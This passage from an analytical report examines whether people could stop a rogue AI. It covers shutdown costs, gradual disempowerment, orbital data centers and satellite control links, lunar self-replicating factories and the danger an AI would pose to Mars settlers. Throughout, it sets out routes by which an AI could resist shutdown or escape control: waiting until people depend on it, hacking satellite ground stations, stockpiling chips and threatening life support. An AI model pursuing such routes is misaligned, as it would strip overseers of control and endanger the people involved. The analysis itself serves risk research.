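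The more harm a shutdown would do, the more likely a takeover has to be before switching off AI is worthwhile. Suppose a takeover would do 1,000 times as much harm as a shutdown, and that the shutdown would reliably prevent it. Switching off would be worthwhile once the chance of a takeover passed 1 in 1,000. If society came to rely on AI so heavily that a shutdown did ten times as much harm, the threshold would rise to 1 in 100. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an AI could benefit from waiting, since people would want stronger evidence before giving it up the longer it had been useful.

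### RAND's last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures the United States might take by itself, at short notice, against a catastrophically dangerous AI that had spread around the world.

| Measure | Why it might fail | Cost to people |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | Buildings and modern designs protect many machines | Massive damage to power and communications, and a risk of nuclear war |
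| Shutting down the global internet | The network has many alternative routes, and a clever AI might find others | Severe disruption of essential services |
| Releasing specialized AI to compete with the rogue AI or remove it | The rogue AI might be more capable | People might lose control of the new AI too |

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution. He considers specialized AI more promising than the other two, but highly speculative. The specialized AI could use whole data centers while the rogue AI relied on computers it had broken into, so people would have a good reason to keep some large sites running.

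An electromagnetic pulse would make sense only if it damaged the AI's ability to threaten people more than it damaged people's ability to fight back. An internet shutdown has a similar problem, because at best it would contain the AI and leave people to organize the rest of the fight without the internet.

These findings are discouraging, but they provide little evidence about AI that still needs people. Vermeer assumes an AI that may be able to survive without human maintainers, so people have already lost much of their leverage when his scenario begins. He also leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centers, though he thinks they are probably a critical part of any overall strategy. He considers only what one country could do alone and at short notice. If countries agreed on plans in advance, many could act locally at the same time and do much less damage to themselves.

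### When nobody needs the workers

People could also lose their leverage without any AI trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments have served people fairly well largely because they needed people to function. For over a century, about 60 percent of US economic output has paid for labor. Workers can therefore strike, and their wages give companies a reason to make what workers want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who sometimes refuse orders.

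If AI did most of this work, an employer could ignore a strike. A government could live on taxes from AI companies, and machines could put down a protest without hesitating. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them.

Competition would push institutions in this direction even if nobody wanted the result. A company that kept people in charge would lose business to one that let AI make decisions faster, and a country that relied on human soldiers might fear one that didn't. AI companies could then spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion. If the government responded by paying everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process.

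The data centers would still have power switches in such a future. But the companies that owned them would rely on what the data centers produced, as would the officials who could order a shutdown and the voters who might demand one. Fewer people would work near the switches. And there might be no attack to notice, because each AI might be doing what its owner had asked.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, the researcher Tom Davidson objects that people could lose their wages and still control the economy, because they would own the companies, land and machines and receive the income from them. If AIs earned their own money, governments could tax more than half of it. He expects this to concentrate power in a small group of people, and asks why the few dozen who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose it. If their AI were trustworthy,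 it would warn them. He guesses that disempowerment of all humans, despite AI that does what people intend, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

This is a good reply to the claim that everyone would lose influence, but in Davidson's version only a few owners and officials would have leverage over AI. Ownership gives people power only while courts and police enforce it, and AI might be doing much of that enforcement too.

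Davidson adds that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. That is true, but a shutdown could also become more disruptive during those years. A response that needed only a new law in 2027 might require declaring a national emergency in 2040.

Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that people would fight back. He criticizes gradual scenarios for including feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down, and for showing society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, which is why a rumor can start a run on a healthy bank. Fear of losing control to AI could therefore cause major conflict long before AI was able to take over.

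Jedlička is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider resistance and expect competitors to displace those who resist. But early opposition would have a large advantage because AI would still need tens of millions of people. Texas gives a small example of the feedback he has in mind. As data centers put more strain on the grid, the state gave itself more power to disconnect them. His argument gives good reason to expect resistance, but it doesn't show that the resistance would succeed.

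### A city and a village

A city of a million people with a large data center on its outskirts has electricians, network engineers and officials who could shut the data center down. But the city's food deliveries, water pumps and payments depend on electricity and networks, so a broad shutdown could leave it short of food and water within days. A village that grows its own food, burns its own wood and has no connection to the grid would barely be affected, but it has no AI infrastructure to shut down.

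More people wouldn't help the village much. Rodriguez estimates that there are probably one to two billion subsistence farmers, but very few of them do anything that a data center needs. Most of the thousands of engineers who know how to run Taiwan's chip factories would struggle to feed themselves for a year, but they have far more leverage than the farmers.

The people best placed to stop an AI would therefore suffer greatly if they did, and an AI could count on their reluctance. A city could make its threat more believable by becoming a little more self-sufficient, like the village. With two weeks of stored food, hand-operated water pumps and hospitals that can work offline, it could hold out several times as long as the data center's diesel. The players in RAND's exercises also wanted more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan before a crisis.

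None of these preparations would preserve the city's leverage once machines could do its workers' jobs.

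## Would computing in orbit put AI beyond human reach?

People can stop a data center on the ground by cutting off its power and fuel. An orbital data center is a satellite or group of satellites that runs AI chips on solar power. It doesn't depend on a power grid or diesel, and nobody can walk up and unplug it. If much of the world's AI moved into orbit, people would lose their quickest way of stopping it.

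### Four chips and a license for a million satellites

Very little AI runs in space today. On October 1, 2026, Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite carrying four of its AI chips as part of Project Suncatcher. *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the tests will last about a year and that the chips can run for only 15 minutes at a time before they have to cool off. The startup Starcloud had already put a single H100 chip in orbit in 2025, and a Chinese network of 12 satellites had run a language model from Alibaba, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a detailed study by Forethought, a research group that works on preparing for advanced AI.

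The plans are much larger. On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, authorized SpaceX to launch up to one million data-center satellites under the name Starmind. Press accounts differ on what SpaceX has to do. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* says the authorization doesn't specify whether the company must launch them all. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, lists the deadlines in the FCC's order, all of which fall on November 25:

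- 2033: one satellite
- 2035: a tenth of the network
- 2038: half of it
- 2040: all of it

GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) explains that these are conditions for keeping the license, and that a satellite counts only once it is working in its assigned orbit. Both accounts can be right, since a company that misses such a deadline doesn't have to launch its remaining satellites but usually loses permission for them. The FCC has accepted SpaceX's plan for dealing with dead satellites only for altitudes below 600 kilometers. Four of the six permitted altitude bands are higher, and SpaceX can't use them until it files a final plan.

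Each satellite would use about 175 kilowatts on average, and SpaceX's collision calculations assume it weighs 3 tonnes, according to YAC News' *US approves up to 1 million SpaceX AI data centre satellites* (2026). A million of them would use 175 gigawatts, nearly twelve times as much as the 96 large AI data centers Epoch AI tracks on the ground combined.

Building the full network would take far more launches than SpaceX is currently allowed. The plan depends on Starship, a very large rocket that has reached orbit only twice. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared. If each one carried 150 tonnes, or 50 satellites, the full network would need 20,000 launches, which would take 138 years at that rate. The 100,000 satellites due by 2035 would need 2,000 launches, but the limit allows about 1,300 by then. Once the network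 was complete, replacing each satellite every five years would take 4,000 launches a year.

Canales, who once worked for a satellite company that opposed the license, expects a pilot fleet at most. Forethought thinks regulators will probably raise the launch limit, because the current US government favors the space industry.

### Sunlight, heat and the price of a rocket

The main attraction of orbit is energy. A satellite can circle the Earth above the line between day and night, where the Sun almost never sets. A solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground, and it needs hardly any batteries.

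But the panel has to be launched, which Forethought estimates currently costs about $1,500 per kilogram. It estimates that solar power in orbit would cost the same as off-grid power on Earth if the launch price fell to about $250 per kilogram. The table shows its estimates of the five-year cost of a gigawatt of computing. The computing equipment accounts for $25.6 billion in every case. On Earth, the total is between $36.8 billion and $42.5 billion.

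| Launch price per kilogram | What Starship would have to achieve | Five-year cost of a gigawatt in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | Reusing the booster about ten times, but not the upper stage | $48.2 billion |
| $100 | Flying both stages about ten times | $35.0 billion |
| $50 | Flying both stages about 25 times | $30.3 billion |

Canales reviewed four other cost models, in which computing in orbit costs from one and a half to more than three times as much as on the ground. Forethought's lower prices depend on rockets that don't exist yet. When it published them in May, SpaceX had reused a Starship booster but had never recovered an upper stage intact and flown it again.

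Cooling is less of an obstacle than it may seem. There is no air or water in space to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it as infrared light. Each square meter of surface gives off

P = εσT⁴

where T is the temperature in kelvins, σ is a physical constant, and ε is close to 1 for ordinary white paint. A flat panel at 20 °C that radiates from both sides gives off about 770 watts per square meter and absorbs about 137 from the Sun and the Earth, for a net loss of 633 watts. A satellite that used 175 kilowatts would therefore need about 276 square meters of panel, slightly more than a tennis court. With the light carbon-fiber radiators that Forethought describes, this would weigh about a tonne. With radiators like those on the International Space Station, it would weigh more than 13 tonnes. Engineers have tested lighter materials on the ground, but nobody has flown such radiators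 at the size a data center needs.

SpaceX's figure of 3 tonnes per satellite looks optimistic. At that weight, one Starship could carry nearly 9 megawatts of computing, compared with about 4 in Forethought's slower scenario. If Forethought's figure is more accurate, the network would need about twice as many launches.

Training new models in orbit would be harder than running finished ones, because thousands of chips have to exchange their changes to the weights at every step of training. Laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second over thousands of kilometers, far less than training a leading model requires. Google hopes to fly satellites within about a kilometer of one another, which might raise the rate to 1,000 or 2,000 gigabits per second.

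This limit would slow an AI's efforts to train a successor in orbit, but it wouldn't stop an AI from continuing to run there. A 175-kilowatt satellite could power 175 H100 chips at a kilowatt each, enough to run about 1,750 of the AIs in Karnofsky's calculation. Today's fastest links could send it a terabyte of weights in less than two minutes.

Forethought concludes that orbital data centers probably won't provide a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030, unless AI speeds up progress enormously. It finds it credible that much, or even most, of the new computing power of the 2030s could go into space. Its slow scenario has about 4 gigawatts in orbit at the end of 2031, while its fast scenario has up to 100 gigawatts at the end of 2030. The fast scenario requires Starship to fly again quickly after each landing by 2027, and more than 10,000 launches in a single year soon afterward. Starship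 has flown to orbit twice so far, so it would have to improve very quickly to keep to that schedule.

### Ten years without a repair

Nobody can replace a broken chip in orbit. Forethought therefore assumes that an orbital data center would lose about 9 percent of its computing power each year. After n years, the share still working would be

0.91ⁿ

which is 62 percent after five years and 39 percent after ten, if the satellites stay up that long.

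The 9 percent comes mainly from a cluster of 16,384 H100 chips that Meta ran on the ground, where 419 failures interrupted the work in 54 days. If every failure had been a dead chip, the rate would be about 17 percent a year. Some failures had other causes, so 9 percent is a reasonable estimate, but radiation and the strain of launch could make the true rate higher. The table compares both figures with 2 percent a month, the low end of the rate IBM has experienced on the ground. IBM's rate includes some faults that software could fix.

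| Years without new satellites | 9 percent lost a year | 17 percent lost a year | 2 percent lost a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 39% | 30% |
| 10 | 39% | 16% | 9% |
| 20 | 15% | 2% | 1% |

The solar panels would probably outlast the chips. Forethought expects cheap silicon panels to lose 8 percent of their output a year, so it assumes the satellite would start with panels about 50 percent larger than it needs. After ten years the panels would still supply about two-thirds of the power the satellite was designed to use, but only 39 percent of the chips would still work.

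Staying in orbit is harder. Satellites like SpaceX's carry thrusters designed to last about five years, and SpaceX says that at the low altitudes where it will begin, a dead satellite falls back to Earth within two years. A fleet at those altitudes might be gone about seven years after it stopped receiving replacements. The ten-year figure would apply only higher up, where a satellite can stay in orbit for decades without thrust. But radiation is stronger there, and Forethought warns that between 800 and 1,000 kilometers, chips could start to degrade within a year or two even with shielding, though thicker shielding would be fairly cheap compared with the chips. Satellites also have to dodge one another and old debris. SpaceX's existing satellites each do this automatically 35 to 40 times a year, but they need up-to-date tracking data on everything else in orbit, and much of that data comes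 from radar stations on the ground.

Even a fleet that lasted only seven years would greatly change the balance between humans and AI. If everyone vanished today, nearly all AI on the ground would stop within about three days. An AI in orbit would keep running for years because it needs neither the power grid nor repair crews. To keep its fleet from shrinking, it would still need chips, satellites and launches from Earth. Replacing 9 percent of a million satellites each year would take 90,000 new satellites and about 1,800 launches. People who controlled the chip factories and launch sites could refuse to supply these, but they would have to keep refusing for years while the AI looked for a way around the refusal.

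### Easy to find and easy to destroy

A data center in orbit has no technicians or guards on site who could physically interfere with it, and nobody could plug in a device to copy the weights. Forethought considers this an advantage for a company that wants to protect its AI from spies. The same isolation would also help an AI avoid human interference.

However, a large satellite is easier to find than a data center on Earth. Governments and amateurs with telescopes can track one every time it passes, while Epoch AI's researchers have located only about half of the world's AI computing power. Forethought concludes that orbital data centers would be harder to steal from than those on Earth but easier to destroy.

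Shooting down satellites one at a time would be expensive. Forethought says an anti-satellite weapon costs tens of millions of dollars, while the satellite it destroys costs a few million. At $20 million per shot, destroying 10,000 satellites would cost $200 billion, and destroying a million would cost $20 trillion. Each hit would also scatter debris that could strike other satellites. With enough debris, the collisions could multiply until nobody could use that part of space, known as Kessler syndrome.

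Such a chain reaction would be a disaster for most countries, but people who were losing to an AI running on satellites in those orbits might find it acceptable, or might resort to a nuclear explosion in space. In July 1962, the United States set off a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometers above the Pacific, and the resulting radiation disabled several satellites over the following months. Either method would also destroy satellites that people rely on for communications and weather forecasts. The United States, China and Russia are developing spacecraft that could approach a satellite and disable it without making debris, but stopping the AI this way would take a great many of them.

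Forethought thinks that the defender of a large satellite network has the advantage, because it can launch replacements in batches while the attacker has to attack satellites one at a time. That is plausible in a war between two countries with rockets. In a conflict between people and an AI, people would probably already control the launch sites, which are large, few and full of fuel. If so, the AI couldn't replace the satellites it lost, and even a slow attack would eventually succeed.

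### Whose law applies?

Satellites are subject to national law, even though no country owns orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires each government to authorize and continually supervise what its companies do in space, and the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. A US court could therefore order SpaceX to switch off a satellite as readily as it could order Amazon to switch off a data center in Mississippi.

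Putting a data center in orbit does reduce the number of governments with authority over it. The operator of a data center in Texas has to satisfy the state, the county and the power company, while the operator of one in orbit deals mainly with two federal agencies, one for launches and one for radio. France or Brazil could regulate what its own citizens send to the satellites but could not seize the hardware passing overhead. Forethought worries that AI developers could exploit uncertainty about which laws apply. It also worries about concentration of power, because only SpaceX, which now owns an AI developer, is close to having a cheap enough rocket.

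The FCC's conditions for Starmind mostly concern radio interference, debris and deadlines. SpaceX must report twice a year on how many satellites it has launched and lost, and how often they had to avoid collisions. The conditions described in press accounts don't cover what the chips compute. The decision may not be final. *Pollution and collision risks* (Pultarova, 2026) reports that opponents in the United States and abroad are looking for ways to overturn it.

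SpaceX would have strong reasons to obey a court order, but an AI that had taken control of the satellites wouldn't. Even then, a government could use the law to block the next launch.

### Who controls the link?

A radio signal reaches a satellite 600 kilometers up in about two milliseconds, so distance doesn't prevent anyone from sending it commands. SpaceX plans to send commands to Starmind by laser through its Starlink internet satellites. If the lasers fail, a backup radio link would let operators check a satellite's condition, track it and send it commands, according to GeekRadar. SpaceX can also command a satellite to leave orbit and burn up. It retired 260 Starlink satellites this way in the six months to May 2026, with a success rate above 99 percent.

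These commands work only while the satellite's own software accepts them. On the ground, if a computer doesn't respond to a shutdown command, somebody can still cut the cable. In orbit, the only backup is a weapon. International radio rules require satellites to carry equipment that stops their transmissions on command, but this doesn't switch off the chips, and the rules don't cover laser communication.

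People could try to isolate the AI instead. A model that can't communicate with Earth can't hire anyone, control a robot or break into a bank. One way to isolate it is to jam its signals, which has had mixed results against Starlink. Russia disrupted the service in Ukraine in 2022 until SpaceX changed its software. In 2026, a more sophisticated Iranian campaign blocked more than 80 percent of the data. SpaceX reduced the loss to about 10 percent in some areas but never fully restored the service.

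A jammer covers only a limited region, though, and jamming the radio would also block people's commands to shut the satellites down. The connection through Starlink makes isolation harder still, because any of the millions of customer dishes could carry messages for an AI. To be sure of cutting it off, people might have to shut down Starlink, which would also disconnect the homes, ships and armies that use it.

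The equipment on the ground is also a weak point for its operators. In 2022, hackers broke into the ground network of the satellite company Viasat and disabled thousands of modems across Europe. An AI could attack SpaceX's control centers in the same way. If it succeeded, it could change the commands the satellites accept, leaving people unable to control them even though the satellites were no farther away than before.

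A careful operator could prevent some of this. Each satellite could carry a simple timer, separate from the AI chips, that cuts the chips' power unless it receives a new coded message every week. Losing contact would then shut the AI down instead of protecting it, so people could stop the AI by jamming the signal. But anyone else who could jam the network or seize its control center could also shut down a company's satellites, which gives companies and armies a reason not to install the timer.

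### Factories that copy themselves

An AI in space would be fully independent of Earth only if it could make its own replacement parts from material on the Moon or the asteroids. Engineers use the word "closure" for the share of its own parts that an industrial system can make. At 100 percent closure, the system needs only raw material and energy from outside.

In 1980, NASA brought together scientists and engineers to study this. They designed a "seed" factory of about 100 tonnes that would land on the Moon, run on sunlight, dig up lunar soil, and build a copy of itself in about a year. They thought it could reach 90 to 96 percent closure. The rest would come from Earth as what they called vitamin parts, such as electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but are very hard to make.

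Those last few percent limit everything else. If the factory doubled every year, it would weigh about 102,000 tonnes after ten years. At 96 percent closure, Earth would have to send about 4,100 tonnes of vitamin parts by then, with the amount doubling each year. If Earth stopped sending them, growth would continue only until the stock ran out. With closure c and a stock of S tonnes, the most the factory could add is

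S ÷ (1 − c)

A stock of 100 tonnes would allow 2,500 tonnes of new machinery at 96 percent closure and 10,000 tonnes at 99 percent. The limit disappears only at 100 percent. Recycling worn-out machines would stretch the supply but wouldn't produce new chips.

In 2013, Philip Metzger, then a physicist at NASA, and three colleagues proposed a cheaper way to start, in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*. People on Earth would steer the first machines by remote control. These machines would make crude metal and simple parts rather than copies of themselves, and each generation would build a slightly more capable one. In their model, landing 12 tonnes of equipment over about 20 years would be enough to produce a self-sustaining industry of 156 tonnes, with 60 humanoid robots. If 41 tonnes were landed, the industry could reach 40,000 tonnes and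 100,000 robots. A few decades later, it could have millions of times the industrial capacity of the United States.

Metzger and his colleagues call their modeling simple and say it needs further analysis. The results depend heavily on guesses about how much each machine can make in a year and how often it breaks. Real experience is tiny by comparison, such as the 122 grams of oxygen that a NASA instrument on the Perseverance rover made from Martian air between 2021 and 2023. Still, the plan is a good answer to the objection that space industry must begin with thousands of tonnes of equipment.

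Both plans leave chipmaking until late. The 1980 group listed electronics among the parts to import, and Metzger and his colleagues would keep importing chips from Earth even after the lunar factories could make almost every other robot part. Chipmaking is especially hard for a young industry. The silicon must contain less than about one foreign atom per billion. A wafer goes through around a thousand steps, and a mistake in any of them can ruin it. ASML's newest chip-printing machine weighs about 150 tonnes, more than NASA's entire seed factory, and hundreds of specialized suppliers make its parts. The Moon has plenty of silicon and an excellent vacuum, but its soil contains very little of the hydrogen and carbon needed for the solvents and light-sensitive coatings used in chip factories.

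Chips are also very light, so they are easy to stockpile. The bare silicon of an H100 weighs about 1.5 grams, so one Starship could carry 100 million of them, not counting memory and packaging. An AI that planned ahead could send decades' worth of chips into space before people objected. But it would first have to get them from factories on Earth, and people would probably notice an order that large.

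Alternatively, it could use worse chips. A Pentium III, a desktop processor from around 2000, could do roughly 4 billion operations per second on about 30 watts. Running one of Karnofsky's AIs, which needs 10¹⁴ operations per second, would take about 25,000 Pentium IIIs and 750 kilowatts, compared with 100 watts on H100s. That is extremely inefficient by today's standards, but four or five Starmind satellites would use as much power, and sunlight in space is free. Chips of that generation are much easier to make, though still far beyond anything in NASA's first lunar factory.

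An AI that could build such an industry on the Moon could almost certainly build one more easily on Earth, which has air, water, scrap metal and existing factories. Space would therefore be most useful as an escape for an AI that people had kept from taking over industry on Earth, but it would still need someone to launch its first hundred tonnes.

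## Would people on Mars or farther away be safer?

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has long wanted to settle Mars, partly as a "back up" planet (Falk 2025, *Book Review*) in case a catastrophe makes Earth uninhabitable. In 2012, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, pointed out a problem with this plan.

### The lunch at SpaceX

Musk and Hassabis met at a conference that year and later had lunch in the canteen of SpaceX's rocket factory. In all the published accounts, Musk describes his plans for Mars, Hassabis brings up AI, and Musk falls silent, but the accounts differ on the details.

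*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Musk saw Mars as an escape from overpopulation and other dangers. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there and destroy them. In Time's *The Control Key* (2023), which quotes Hassabis, Musk was worried about a world war, an asteroid or the collapse of civilization, and Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. Musk soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

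The investor Peter Thiel told a more dramatic version to the New York Times in June 2025. In the passage quoted by the blog New Savanna (2025), Musk and Hassabis each say they are working on the most important project in the world, and Hassabis adds, "my A.I. will be able to follow you to Mars." Thiel thought it took Musk until 2024 to absorb this. According to UnHerd (2025), Thiel said Musk had seen Mars as a political alternative to Earth but came to believe that "the socialist US government, the woke AI" would follow him there.

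Thiel called his version rough, and it fits badly with the DeepMind investment, which suggests that Musk took the warning seriously at once. Musk also denies that he overlooked the problem. Basenor's *Musk on Mars* (2026), a post by a Tesla accessories seller, quotes him writing in July 2026 that he had "always known" that dangers from Earth would threaten Mars too. He argued that the difficulty of traveling between planets reduces the risk.

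In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Musk why a dangerous AI wouldn't follow people to Mars, since SpaceX's model, Grok, would be on the ship. Musk said he wasn't sure AI was his main worry. He wanted intelligence and consciousness to spread, and he expected nearly all intelligence in the future to be AI. He said he was "very pro-human" and wanted people to come along, but he didn't think they could control something vastly more intelligent than they are. If AI follows people to Mars, going there could still serve to preserve intelligence of some kind, but it wouldn't keep people independent.

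Two months later, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that AI "could kill us all", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (2026). Hassabis has lately sounded more hopeful about space, linking advanced AI to a golden era in which people explore the galaxy, according to Fortune (2025).

### Sending a terabyte to Mars

A crew needs six to nine months to reach Mars with today's rockets, and can leave only about every 26 months, when the planets line up well. An AI's weights could travel by laser. NASA tested such a link between 2023 and 2025 with the Psyche spacecraft, which is on its way to an asteroid. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at the test's top speed of 267 megabits per second, sending a one-terabyte model would take

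8 × 10¹² ÷ (2.67 × 10⁸) ≈ 30,000 seconds

or a little over eight hours. NASA JPL, the laboratory that ran the test, reports that Psyche could still reach this speed about 53 million kilometers away, roughly as far as Mars at its closest. The link was slower at greater distances. The 25-megabit figure in the table comes from NASA, and the travel times for the weights and the signal are calculated from the speeds and distances.

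| Distance | Where Mars would be | Speed in megabits per second | Time to send a terabyte | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million km | At its closest | 267 | 8 hours | 3 minutes |
| 225 million km | At its average distance | 25 | 4 days | 13 minutes |
| 390 million km | Near its farthest | 8.3 at best | 11 days | 22 minutes |
| 390 million km | Near its farthest | 6.25 sustained | 15 days | 22 minutes |

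The laboratory also wanted to confirm that the speed falls with the square of the distance, and it did. Going from 225 to 390 million kilometers should cut 25 megabits per second to 8.3, which is the best speed Psyche achieved at the greater distance.

These numbers somewhat overstate how fast a link to a Mars settlement would be. Psyche sent data to Earth, where a telescope with a five-meter mirror collected the faint light. A settlement would need its own large receiver to get data as quickly. A single ground station also has no view of Mars for about half of each day, and clouds can block the laser. In two years, the test sent only 13.6 terabits, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Deep Space Communications Demo Exceeds Project Expectations* (2025). That is 1.7 terabytes, less than two copies of the model. But settlers would want a fast link for medical advice, software and letters from home,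 so they would probably build most of what an AI needed. Even if the transfer took ten times as long as the table's worst case, it would be done in about five months.

The weights would also need a computer able to run them, and no machine now on Mars comes close. The main computer on NASA's Perseverance rover has 2 gigabytes of storage, enough for one five-hundredth of the file. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a settlement would need at least 13 to hold the weights and perhaps 16 to run the model comfortably. At a kilowatt each, 16 chips would use 16 kilowatts, less than a fifth of what the International Space Station's solar panels produce for a crew of seven.

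Settlers could refuse to have such a computer, which would make the file useless. That would be a real defense, but they would give up a lot, because a small group with too much work to do would have more use for AI than almost anyone on Earth. If they brought an AI with them, as Patel expects, a hostile AI on Earth wouldn't have to send the weights. It might only have to send an update that changed how the settlers' model behaved. A one-gigabyte update would take 16 minutes, even at 8.3 megabits per second.

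### What the delay prevents

When Mars is farthest from Earth, an AI on Earth controlling a robot there would wait about 44 minutes to see the result of each movement. With that delay, it couldn't catch a falling tool, fight a settler or talk its way past a guard. NASA already works around the delay by giving its rovers a plan for the day and letting them steer around rocks themselves.

A copy of the AI running on Mars could control robots, doors and air pumps there as quickly as it could on Earth, and it could work for years without instructions. The signal delay between the planets would matter only if it had to coordinate with copies on Earth. Even then, since all the copies would have the same weights, each could often guess what the others would do.

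The delay would also hurt people. If the settlement's AI began to misbehave, engineers on Earth couldn't take over the controls in time to help. NASA also stops sending commands to its Mars spacecraft for about two weeks around the time Mars passes behind the Sun, because the Sun can garble them. During that period, a settlement would need relay satellites or have to manage without help from Earth.

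Slow data links give settlers one advantage. A short warning arrives within minutes, while the weights of a large model take hours or days. If people on Earth noticed the transfer when it began, settlers could switch off the receiver long before it finished. They would have much less chance of stopping a short command to an AI they already relied on, because the command would arrive as quickly as the warning.

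The Moon offers even less protection, and SpaceX now plans to build there first. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026) quotes Musk saying that a self-growing city might take less than 10 years on the Moon but more than 20 on Mars. A signal reaches the Moon in 1.3 seconds, so an AI on Earth could steer slow machines there directly. In 2013, a NASA laser sent 622 megabits per second from lunar orbit, fast enough to transfer a terabyte in less than four hours.

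### Air from a machine

If a town on Earth loses power for a week, most of its residents will survive. They can still breathe the air, and they can often boil river water or walk to the next town. On Mars, the air is about 95 percent carbon dioxide, at less than 1 percent of Earth's sea-level pressure, and the average temperature is around −60 °C. Xataka On reports that the soil also contains high concentrations of perchlorates, which are toxic and make farming harder.

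An adult uses about 0.84 kilograms of oxygen a day. The experiment on Perseverance, a small test that met its goals, made 122 grams in two years, which would last one person about three and a half hours. A settlement of 1,000 people would need 840 kilograms every day, plus machines to remove the carbon dioxide they breathed out. If those machines stopped in a sealed habitat with 100 cubic meters of air per person, carbon dioxide would rise by about half a percentage point a day and reach 5 percent, a dangerous level, in nine or ten days.

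The machines need continuous power. Sunlight on Mars is less than half as strong as on Earth, and in 2018 a planet-wide dust storm blocked so much of it that NASA's solar-powered Opportunity rover shut down for good. A settlement would need nuclear reactors or enough stored energy to get through months of dust.

An AI that controlled these systems could kill everyone on Mars far more easily than it could kill everyone on Earth. It could turn off the air and wait, without having to design a disease or hunt anyone down. The settlers would be worse off than King Island's emus because they would be concentrated in a few buildings with nowhere to run. Threatening to turn off the air might also be enough to make them obey.

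Careful design could reduce this danger. Engineers could divide the settlement into sections with separate air supplies, give every valve a manual handle, and use simple controllers that accept no outside messages. The settlers would also have some leverage as long as the AI needed them to repair its chips and power supply. But this defense requires settlers who can run everything themselves, and the fewer settlers there are, the more they would need AI.

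### How many settlers?

If a hostile AI took over Earth, a settlement that depended on cargo from Earth would die or have to accept the AI's terms. An independent settlement would have to make everything it needed.

Published estimates of how many people a colony needs vary widely because they measure different things. *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) simulated colonists with four personality types who had to produce air, water and food and remove waste. Each of these four jobs required two skills. A colony counted as stable if it had at least 10 people, or recovered quickly to that number, throughout 28 years. A starting group of 22 was enough. But these colonists had plenty of resources and received shipments from Earth, so the result applies to a supplied outpost, not to a colony that would have to survive without Earth. It also can't be checked against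 a real colony, because none exists.

In *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (2020), the engineer Jean-Marc Salotti asked how few people could survive if the shipments stopped. He compared the hours of work needed for survival with the hours the settlers could provide. Larger groups do better because one greenhouse or furnace can serve many people. Under his assumptions about Mars, a settlement needed at least 110 people to provide enough hours. That estimate is within Rodriguez's range for the genetic minimum, but it assumes a simple way of life and depends heavily on how much work each task takes.

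Musk's estimates are far larger. He has suggested that a million people could live on Mars by 2050. In a 2019 post quoted in International Business Times' *Elon Musk Admits SpaceX Mars Mission 'Far More Dangerous'*, he said it would take about 20 years to send the million tons of cargo that he hoped would make a city sustainable. At 150 tonnes per ship, that would take nearly 6,700 landings. Only about nine good launch windows occur in 20 years, so more than 700 ships would have to leave in each one.

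Even a million people might not be enough for a Mars settlement to survive without supplies from Earth. No country that small makes all its own medicines, computers and machine tools. Taiwan has 23 million people and still buys its most advanced chip-printing machines from the Netherlands. Settlers could live with simpler technology, but they couldn't fall back on farming with hand tools as survivors on Earth could, since their crops would need pressurized greenhouses.

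Robots could make up for the shortage of people. If machines did 99 percent of the work, 10,000 settlers might run an industry that would otherwise need a million. But machines this capable would also come close to making AI self-sufficient. A small settlement would therefore probably need the technology it was trying to escape in order to become independent of Earth.

In *A City on Mars* (2023), the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith raise a more basic problem. Nobody knows whether people can safely conceive, carry and raise children in Martian gravity, which is 38 percent of Earth's. No one has spent more than about three days at a time on the Moon, and everyone who has lived on a space station has been weightless, so there is no direct evidence about the effects of long stays in partial gravity. A settlement that couldn't have healthy children would last one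 generation. The Weinersmiths recommend doing decades of research first, then sending many people at once.

They also argue that Earth would be a better home than Mars even after a nuclear war or severe climate change. This is a strong argument against using Mars as insurance for most disasters, since a bunker on a ruined Earth would still have breathable air outside and water nearby. The argument is weaker if the threat is a hostile AI that keeps searching for survivors, because their safety would then depend on whether Mars is any harder for it to reach.

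### Ships that can be overtaken

If Mars is too close, people might try to go to another star. The nearest is about 4.2 light-years away, so a ship traveling at 1 percent of the speed of light would take roughly 420 years to reach it. Accelerating a 10,000-tonne ship to that speed would take at least 4.5 × 10¹⁹ joules, about as much energy as humanity uses in 26 days.

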